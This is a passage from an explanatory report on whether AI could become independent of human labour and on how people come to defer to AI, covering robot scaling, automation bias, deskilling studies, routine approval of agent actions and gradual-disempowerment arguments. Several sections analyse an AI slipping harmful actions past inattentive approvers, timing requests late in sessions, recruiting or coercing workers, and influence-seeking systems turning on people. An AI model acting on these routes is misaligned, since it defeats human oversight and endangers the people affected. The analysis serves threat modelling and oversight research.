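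Davidson and Hadshar think this is too fast. A robot's price today covers only a small share of the factory's cost, because companies spread that cost over many years. Recovering it in one year instead of ten, for example, would make that part of the price ten times higher. A new factory also takes a year or two to build, and finishing one in weeks would be extremely expensive. These corrections bring the estimate to between one and two years. But human engineers and managers might account for half the cost of a robot, and AI could do their work cheaply. The final estimate is about a year or less.

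Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar figure from national statistics. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would need roughly two years to reproduce those buildings and equipment. AI that ran the factories better could shorten this to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar call all of this tentative, and at one point give a looser estimate of a few years. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, though the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in about two.

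Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses much more detailed data. American government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and Binder used them to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvested only half its output and people consumed the rest, output would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are useless without extra workers.

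Binder also estimates that a robot could pay for itself in six weeks, compared with five months in the other calculation. Both value an hour of the robot's work at about $30, and nearly all of the difference comes from the price of the robot, which Binder puts at $30,000. Neither calculation subtracts the cost of repairs.

Growth could also speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling took a year, nine doublings would take five and a quarter years and multiply the number of robots by 512.

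During the early years, though, this process would probably need more people. Binder expects large numbers of people to take factory jobs while investors compete to build robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, not counting the people who make the parts.

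### Very small machines

The third stage is much more speculative. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think very small machines might eventually double as quickly. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the case for doubling every week. However, machines that multiplied this fast would also have to do much more complicated work than a fruit fly can, such as making chips and mending power lines.

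Cotra thinks such machines might arrive before good robots. A superintelligent AI could direct people and robots in laboratories until they produced something small, partly biological and able to copy itself. The number of people needed could then fall to zero without passing through the stages above, as in Yudkowsky's early scenario. Lee agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. He points out that engineers have built aeroplanes that outperform birds in some ways but still don't know how to build a bird.

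### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance of it within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee distrusts forecasts of quick change because he has written about robots that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he watched delivery robots from the company Starship carry lunches around a university campus. The simple boxes on wheels seemed to work well and looked likely to be everywhere soon. Starship has grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs and low profits held them back. Even after somebody builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more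 that are cheap and easy to repair.

**Hands.** Lee doesn't think current robots can handle objects nearly as well as people. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of fabric, which slip if the robot grips too lightly and distort if it grips too hard. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that engineers lack sensors that could record what a hand feels, so they can't train robots on that data. One reply is that self-driving cars' cameras are also worse than human eyes, and the cars make up for it with lasers and radar.

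Cotra thinks robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do, and Binder gives good evidence for this view. People have handled radioactive material through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Skilled control can make up for a crude hand. People could also redesign the work, for example by mounting a tool directly on the robot's arm.

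A Reuters report, *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), supports Cotra in one way and Lee in another. Half a dozen industry executives and researchers told Reuters that humanoids lack the intelligence for general work. The report also describes a training centre in Liuzhou where people wearing headsets steer humanoids through jobs such as sorting crates and making coffee. A novice might get one usable movement in 300 attempts, and an experienced trainer one in 50. Since even experienced people fail at most attempts, the robot's body, or at least the way people control it, must be part of the problem.

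**Repair.** A human body can work for decades and heals when cut. Lee contrasts this with a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), which summarises an article in *The Economist*, reports that the American company Reflex Robotics is trying to make joints that last for 20 million bends. A joint that bent every two seconds, day and night, would reach that limit in about 15 months.

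Suppose a million robots had 20 such joints each. About 43,000 joints would wear out every day. If a technician could replace ten a day, the repairs would take more than 4,000 people. Robots with good enough hands could do the repairs themselves, so better hands would also make poor durability less of a problem.

Cotra expects AI to learn the tacit knowledge of TSMC's engineers, but chip factories would still depend on thousands of less profitable suppliers. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked who would bother to automate those suppliers. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do it. She thinks physical work will follow the same pattern as mental work, where programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but later a single kind of AI model learned to write code, essays and answers about history at around the same time.

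That comparison is encouraging for her forecast, but language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, and there is no equivalent record of people fixing pumps. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Cotra discusses his argument that AI must fail in real conditions to learn from its failures, and that people may not want it tested on them. This would slow the development of robot nurses more than that of robots in closed factories, where the owner can accept some broken equipment.

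### Inside the chip factory

Chip factories are already among the most automated workplaces. In the newest ones, vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of silicon wafers from machine to machine, and people rarely touch a wafer. Yet TSMC employs tens of thousands of people, many of them in engineering and research.

Lee thinks companies automated most of the routine jobs long ago, and people remain because machines sometimes need fixing. If so, the remaining jobs are the hardest to automate. He also doubts that replacing the staff would be hugely profitable, since a factory might not produce chips much faster without them.

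Cotra thinks the main benefit of automation would be more factories. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and trained staff are scarce, as TSMC found in Arizona, so robots or AI systems that could do their work would let chip companies expand. Lee agrees that this would be valuable, but thinks the shortage may be of knowledge rather than manual labor. Neither had figures on how much of TSMC's work people still do, and without them it is impossible to tell whether chip factories are close to running without people or have only automated the easy tasks.

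### Robots in late 2026

Cotra said she would expect self-sufficiency to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee said that a rapid increase in the number of humanoid robots, even fairly poor ones, would suggest he was wrong.

Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Counterpoint's total for the first nine months was over 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

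Other counts differ, perhaps because researchers disagree about which machines are humanoid. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives the research firm IDC's count of nearly 25,000 for the first half of the year. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives an industry group's count of over 40,000 for China alone.

Most of these robots don't do the kind of work an AI would need. About 60% of humanoids collect data, take part in research or entertain people, according to Life.ru. Counterpoint Research found that manufacturing made up 13% of the market in the first half of the year, and warehouses and logistics made up 5%. Those shares add up to about 4,000 robots, compared with around 570,000 ordinary robotic arms made in 2025. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops.

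The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reports field tests of humanoids at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, but also experts' doubts that the robots will make factories as efficient as their supporters claim. AgiBot, the Chinese company that ships the most humanoids, had made 20,000 by September. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company calls long-term maintenance an entirely separate challenge from building a prototype. Lee makes much the same point, but AgiBot makes it despite having good reason to sound optimistic.

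If the robots became good enough, manufacturers could probably supply them quickly. Replacing 30 million workers would take about ten million robots if each did the work of three people by running day and night. Manufacturers have built roughly 60,000 humanoids so far, so that number would have to double between seven and eight times. That would take a little over seven years if the number doubled every year, or about 15 years if it doubled every two.

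The supply of parts would limit early growth. A humanoid needs about six planetary reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if they were used for nothing else. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand, and that if demand surged at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. These figures don't include any help from the robots themselves. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives a more conventional forecast of just over 510,000 shipments by 2030.

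So the number of robots probably doesn't rule out Cotra's ten years. It would be harder for robots to become skilled and durable within the next few years, and then learn thousands of different jobs. That could happen if AI keeps improving as quickly as it has in 2026, which makes Lee's fifty years look too long. But to be self-sufficient, AI and robots would have to do every essential job, including ones that nobody has started to automate, so ten years still seems optimistic.

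### The last 1% of the work

Lee thinks that for most jobs the cheapest arrangement will be a simple robot working with a person. The robot might be bolted to the floor and do 99% of the work, while the person carries parts to it and repairs it. As robots got cheaper, companies would build more of them and keep hiring people for the last 1%. He also warns against assuming that robots will soon do the last 1% too. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving car software already handled 99% of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

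Even if machines did nearly all the work, many people could still be needed. Suppose 30 million people are needed today. If machines did 99% of the work, 300,000 people would still be needed, and if they did 99.99%, 3,000 would.

But this assumes that the remaining work can be combined into full-time jobs, which is difficult when the work is in different places. Suppose the AI depends on 20,000 scattered sites, such as mines, substations and factories, and each needs one person there at all times in case something breaks. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes four people per site, each working 42 hours. The AI would then need at least 80,000 people, even if they spent most of their time waiting.

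| Share of the work that machines do | People left if location doesn't matter | People left if each site needs four |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 99% | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 | 80,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 | 80,000 |

Once about 99.7% of the tasks are automated, automating more doesn't reduce the number of people needed unless some sites can do without people. To need fewer, the AI would have to reorganise the work. If each crew of four travelled between ten sites, 8,000 people would be enough, but a broken machine might have to wait for a crew. Repairs at a mine with a stockpile could wait a week, but repairs at a substation that powered a data centre probably couldn't. The AI could also close sites it didn't need, or build new ones close together.

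Binder gives a good reason to think that a few tasks that are hard to automate wouldn't prevent rapid growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But this also means that automation alone wouldn't make an AI independent of people. If machines did 95% of the work, the number of people needed would fall from 30 million to 1.5 million, but if production then grew 20-fold, the AI would need 30 million again. To reduce the number of people it needed, the AI would have to automate work faster than production grew.

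### Why a few thousand people would be different

Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency, in which an AI population depended on only a thousand unskilled people who wore head cameras and took the AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee agreed that an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people can. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, and he hoped they wouldn't put up with it.

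Cotra had been imagining a few thousand people doing odd jobs alongside millions of robots. Lee still thought thousands was too low because the jobs would be so spread out. The 20,000-site example supports him, though its minimum of 80,000 people is also far below the tens of millions he first suggested. An AI that could choose where to build might need a number much closer to Cotra's.

With so few jobs to fill, willing or coerced people might be enough, as Cotra warns. If one person in a million would knowingly work for an AI that had turned against humanity, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, more than enough to fill 3,000 jobs but only a tenth of the number needed for 80,000. Today's supply chain would need more than one person in 300 to be willing, and many of them would already have to be chip engineers or electricians. An AI that guided workers through cameras and earpieces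 could use almost anyone who was healthy and followed instructions, though it would still have to get them to the right places.

A smaller workforce would also be easier to coerce. Holding 3,000 people at a few sites would be like running a large prison, while controlling 300,000 people at 20,000 sites would be more like occupying a country. A smaller workforce would also cost less. At $100,000 each, 3,000 workers would cost $300 million a year, which a successful company could afford, while 30 million workers would cost $3 trillion.

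An AI might not know when it had reached this point, and people might not either. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do some tasks here and there, and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace. A company could test one factory by sending the staff home for a month. Testing the whole supply chain would require everyone who worked in it to stay home at the same time.

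## How individuals come to defer to AI

*Deference* means accepting an AI's judgment or decision without forming one's own. It can develop without deliberate persuasion, and without the AI wanting anything. For example, a worker who has received a thousand sensible instructions from an AI through an earpiece has little reason to keep questioning each one, because the next is probably sensible too. Deference affects how much help an AI would need, because someone who defers is already helping, and the AI didn't have to find or recruit them.

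### How checking fades

Suppose the legal owner of the AI's warehouse relies on the AI to draft letters, choose suppliers and prepare permits. At first the owner reads everything. After that, things might go like this:

1. The AI's work is usually right. If one document in 200 contains a mistake, an owner who checks 100 of them has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong.
2. Checking takes effort. If it takes ten minutes, and a mistake takes five hours to put right, checking saves time only when more than one document in 30 is wrong.
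3. The owner checks less often and so finds even fewer mistakes, which looks like more evidence that there are none.
4. The owner rarely writes a document without help and gets worse at it.
5. Eventually the owner can't tell a good document from a bad one, even after reading it carefully.

The first three steps are quite sensible. At one mistake in 200, checking everything would take about 33 hours for every five hours it saved. But the owner will probably carry on in the same way if mistakes become more common or much more expensive, because they have stopped making the checks that would reveal the change. The evidence for the last two steps is mixed.

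### Reasonable trust and automation bias

People have always deferred to better judges, and they are often right to. Suppose an AI answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, a person manages 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23% of questions, and the AI will be right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. If the person has no other way to tell who is right, they should accept the AI's answer.

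*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. Trusting a reliable instrument is reasonable, but a pilot who still trusts it when the view through the window shows it is wrong has automation bias.

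In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast this with giving a tool one part of a task, as when someone adds up a bill on a calculator but still decides what belongs on the bill. They accept that surrender can be rational when the AI is the better judge, but they worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

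One test of whether trust in an AI is reasonable is whether anybody would notice if the AI got worse. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Each doctor saw one alert at a time, so none of them could work out these rates. However careful the doctors are, somebody has to measure such a program's record for trust in it to be reasonable.

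### What people do with wrong advice

Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people think of ten. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

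People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to ChatGPT got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

The 80% figure overstates the effect of wrong advice a little, because many of these people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. If wrong advice affected only the people who asked for it, then about 27% of the time it led them to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have been correct. That is still a lot, and they didn't seem to notice. People with access to ChatGPT were 77% confident on average, compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) offers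 similar evidence, since it found that people were less willing to admit they didn't know even when the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy.

Experts do somewhat better, but wrong suggestions still mislead them. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

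We can't tell from this experiment how often radiologists follow bad advice at work, because no patient's health was at stake and a hospital would soon stop using a system that was wrong this often. It does show that many years of practice only partly protect them from being misled. In another study, wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert, so the problem is partly a general weakness in how people take advice. But unlike a human expert, one AI system may be advising thousands of doctors at once.

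An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They may have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

### Whether the skill fades

The best-known evidence for the fourth step comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but only on certain days. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one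 adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

The six-percentage-point difference is probably not due to chance, though the true figure could be anywhere from about two to ten. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else that changed that winter could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

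A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of patients before they had AI, 31.5% while they had it and 30.0% after losing it. Six doctors did worse in the last period than in the first, five did better and two did about the same.

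Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone, and they cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they were using AI. The Polish doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. It seems more likely that they had got used to waiting for the AI to mark adenomas for them. Attention can recover quickly, unlike a lost skill, but patients examined on days when the AI is off may still have adenomas missed.

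The risk is probably greater for people who never learn the skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained from them. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had saved a lot of time without this loss. According to the paper, this is because a chatbot can do all of the reasoning that a calculator leaves to the student.

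### Handing over personal decisions

People also ask AI how to live. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and other researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a week in December 2025. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In one of their examples, a person who cares about a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write their public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their view, they have acted against their own values.

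The researchers used other Claude models to grade the conversations because reading private chats would have been slow and intrusive. The most common serious problem was a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 that carried this risk. Severe cases of people handing over moral judgments or personal decisions were rarer, but still more common than one in 10,000.

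Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked the chatbot for the wording and timing of every message to a romantic partner, and apparently sent what they got. A few later told the chatbot they regretted it, and one common phrase was "it wasn't me". About one conversation in 5,600 showed signs that someone had acted against their values. This is probably an undercount, because most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot.

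In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. This matters because companies partly train chatbots on what users like. Conversations with these risks also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only mean that different people were sending in ratings.

These rates are reassuring about most conversations, but the researchers judged each conversation alone, so they would have missed someone who gradually stopped making their own decisions over a year. They also chose not to count ordinary deference or every lost skill as harm. In their view, someone who can't navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. That seems fair for a traveller, but it is less reassuring when a person's job is to check the AI, because the skill they are losing may be the one they need for checking.

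### Approval that has become routine

Companies often respond to fears about AI agents by requiring a person to approve the agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, can ask permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

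Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and at some point replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most of these requests. The testers were also working on made-up projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. But even if people at work were four times as careful, nearly half the dangerous commands would get through.

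The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were still part of the process, but they caught only six commands that the check missed, so adding their review to it would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943 out of 1,053.

Other people avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and finds that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent do everything without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, approving an ordinary command like "python3 setup.py" allows any code in that file to run.

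Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use agents for software work and surveyed another 115. How closely people examined a request depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was and how much time they had. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only mean the person is tired.

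People without a technical background supervise agents better than this might suggest, at least for a few minutes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of those seven and about 94% of the actions that the task required, so they were clearly distinguishing between the two. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Still, 12 of them let the agent read private messages, though the task didn't require it.

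Even a careful person can judge only what the request shows them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. Copying a customer list into a folder is harmless, and so is sharing an empty folder with a supplier, but together they give the supplier the list. Similarly, if the AI looks at 30 builders for the warehouse and sends its owner the best three, the owner chooses the builder, but the AI has already rejected the other 27. If it also recommends one of the three, and the owner always accepts its recommendations, the AI has made the whole decision before the owner sees it.

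Routine approval also makes it easier for an AI to use the few people who have the access it needs. The AI had only about a 2% chance of finding someone who would knowingly help among the 20 people who could approve a certain change at a power company. But if the change looked like any other request, and they were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, each of them would approve it 86% of the time. Requiring two independent approvals would lower this only to about 75%. Engineers at a power company are presumably more careful than people testing made-up code, but an AI they already work with would have many chances to ask.

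### How many errors get through

If a person has to approve everything an agent does, the number of errors that get through depends on how often the agent is wrong, how often the person really checks, and how likely a check is to find the error. The figures below are invented and apply to 10,000 actions.

| Situation | Wrong actions | Share that the person checks | Chance that a check finds the error | Errors caught | Errors let through |
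|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agent, careful person | 100 | 50% | 80% | 40 | 60 |
| Better agent, routine approval | 20 | 5% | 80% | about 1 | about 19 |
| Unfamiliar work, faded skill | 200 | 5% | 50% | 5 | 195 |

Routine approval doesn't look so bad in the second row. The person checks very little, yet fewer errors get through than before because the agent has improved. Going back to checking half the actions would catch about seven more errors, but it would mean checking another 4,500 actions, which most employers wouldn't pay for.

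In the third row, the work has changed and the agent is wrong ten times as often. On average, the person would catch the first error only after about 2,000 actions, 40 of them wrong. With the habits and skill of the first row, they would catch one after about 125 actions.

The table also assumes that errors occur at random. An AI trying to get one harmful action past the person in the second row would have a 96% chance of succeeding, compared with 60% for the person in the first row. It could improve its chances further by waiting until late in a long session. So routine approval may be a reasonable check on a reliable agent's honest mistakes and still be nearly useless against an agent that is trying to get a harmful action approved.

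### When people trust machines too little

People don't always defer to AI. Sánchez describes a trial in which half of 50 doctors used GPT-4 to work through difficult cases and the other half worked without it. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors who used it might have asked the wrong questions or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test why they did so much worse than the model. More deference would probably have helped them, at least on these cases.

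The experienced doctors in Norway got no measurable benefit from AI either. Pedersen and colleagues mention *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use a program's advice, as one possible reason. Some of the doctors also found the AI's sound signal disturbing.

A Swedish trial of breast screening gives the best evidence that giving AI part of the work can improve the results. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two people, as usual, or with AI support. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support, so the smaller workload doesn't seem to have led to more missed cancers. The evidence that AI makes doctors worse comes from small or artificial studies. But researchers usually design large trials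 to look for benefits, so harm might be harder to see even if it were common.

### Keeping people checking

Telling people that AI makes mistakes may not be enough to stop them from deferring to it. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, but those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received the normal advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been correct, which reduced the effect of wrong advice but did not eliminate it.

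Giving users more control can also backfire. Yan let some people set rules in advance for whether an agent could spend money, send messages, delete things and read private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the agent asked, they mostly said yes. About 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, compared with 40% for people who decided on each action one at a time. The people who set rules felt just as much in control, even though they stopped fewer of these actions. Yan didn't assign everyone to these groups at random, so the exact gap is uncertain.

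Asking people about fewer, larger decisions looks more promising. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of its requests to run a command but 39% of its plans. Plans are easier to understand, and users see them before the work is done, when rejecting them wastes little effort. Experienced users seem to move in this direction by themselves. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they approve more actions automatically than beginners do but also interrupt the agent more often. So a person who checks fewer individual steps may still be paying attention.

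An employer could find out whether its staff are still checking by copying Anthropic's experiment and occasionally including a harmless fake among the real requests. Sánchez suggests that hospitals track how often doctors disagree with an AI and test how well they do without it. Regular work without AI might also help preserve a skill, but it is unlikely to be enough by itself. The Polish doctors were already working without AI on some days, and they found fewer adenomas on those days.

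## How widespread deference could end in a loss of control

A doctor who has got used to AI can go back to looking carefully, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial suggests that this may not take long. It would be much harder for a whole economy to stop relying on AI. By the time every bank relied on AI to decide who gets a loan, the staff who used to decide might have retired, and a bank that hired new ones would be slower and more expensive than its rivals. Some researchers fear that people could lose control of society through a series of such decisions, each of them sensible, even if no AI tried to take control.

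### How the idea developed

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which one malicious system suddenly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong. He started from the fact that trial and error works only for goals that somebody can measure. A police force can easily count reported crimes but not the crimes it prevented. If it asked a powerful AI to reduce the number of reports, discouraging complaints might work as well as catching burglars.

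People would notice some of these failures and correct them. Christiano expects the corrections to become too complicated for people, who would then hand that job to AI as well and give it another measurable goal. Throughout this scenario, which he calls "going out with a whimper", people would be getting richer and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

The same post describes a more violent ending, in which some AI systems have learned to seek influence. They would make themselves useful until a war or natural disaster, when so many could fail or turn on people at once that nobody could recover. Even without a disaster, a general might one day give an order that the army ignores.

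In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that people could lose the knowledge needed to run civilisation. Each generation has to teach it to the next, and Russell estimates that about 100 billion people have spent roughly a trillion years in total on this teaching and learning, or ten years each. If machines could run everything, people would have much less reason to make the effort. Russell calls the result enfeeblement. It would be hard to reverse, because eventually nobody would be left to teach the missing skills.

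*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, tells a story about companies that come to run without people. Software first helps managers and then replaces them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and energy begin to trade mainly with each other, forming what Critch calls a production web. They sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people agree that something is wrong, everyone depends on the companies, and their sites are well defended. The companies eventually use up the farmland and drinking water.

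Critch tells the story three times, changing whether AI replaces managers or engineers first and whether banks fall behind or automate themselves. Each version ends the same way because competition drives the process, regardless of who carries out each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one person wanders off. Shutting down one dangerous AI or company might change very little. The three versions illustrate this idea well, but they aren't evidence for it, because Critch chose the endings.

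### The six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turned these worries into a general argument. It makes six claims:

1. People take part in large systems such as governments and markets, which broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep these systems useful to people: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' need for human work and thought.
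3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both of these protections will weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI will be better at producing those results.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make failures in the others worse.
6. If the failures grow together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

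Christiano was describing what might happen if researchers failed to make AIs that try to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every AI did what its owner asked. A bank's AI could follow the bank's instructions perfectly while the banking system as a whole did less and less for ordinary customers.

### Why institutions serve people

The argument depends most on the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work. Someone who buys a coffee relies on farmers, drivers and baristas, most of whom work for their own benefit. They supply the coffee because the customer has money, and the customer usually has money because somebody needs the customer's work. If AI did that work, the customer would have no wages to spend, and companies would have less reason to make coffee.

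Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments. States needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. States also needed taxes. The paper's main example of a state that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens is the *rentier state*, whose government lives on income such as oil revenue. It can spend some of that money keeping the army and the elite loyal, and has less need to listen to everyone else.

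Norway complicates this example, because it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where a government gets its money. But the Norwegian government still needs its citizens to work as police officers, soldiers and clerks. No government has yet been able to do without both its citizens' taxes and their work, so we don't know what would happen if one could.

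Suppose the town with the AI's warehouse collects $20 million a year in taxes, $15 million of it from residents' wages. If the council drove the residents away, it would lose three-quarters of its income. Ten years later, several more automated warehouses have opened, and the town collects $30 million, of which only $4 million comes from residents. It can afford better parks than before. But if the residents and the warehouse owners wanted different things, the council would risk only 13% of its income by siding with the owners.

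### Economy, culture and state

Companies would adopt AI because their competitors did, even if their managers disliked the idea. Training a human expert takes years, while a company can copy an AI as soon as it has enough computers. The shift to AI could begin before AI was good enough to do the job. A student who expects AI to take over translation has less reason to become a translator, and the resulting shortage would give companies another reason to use AI.

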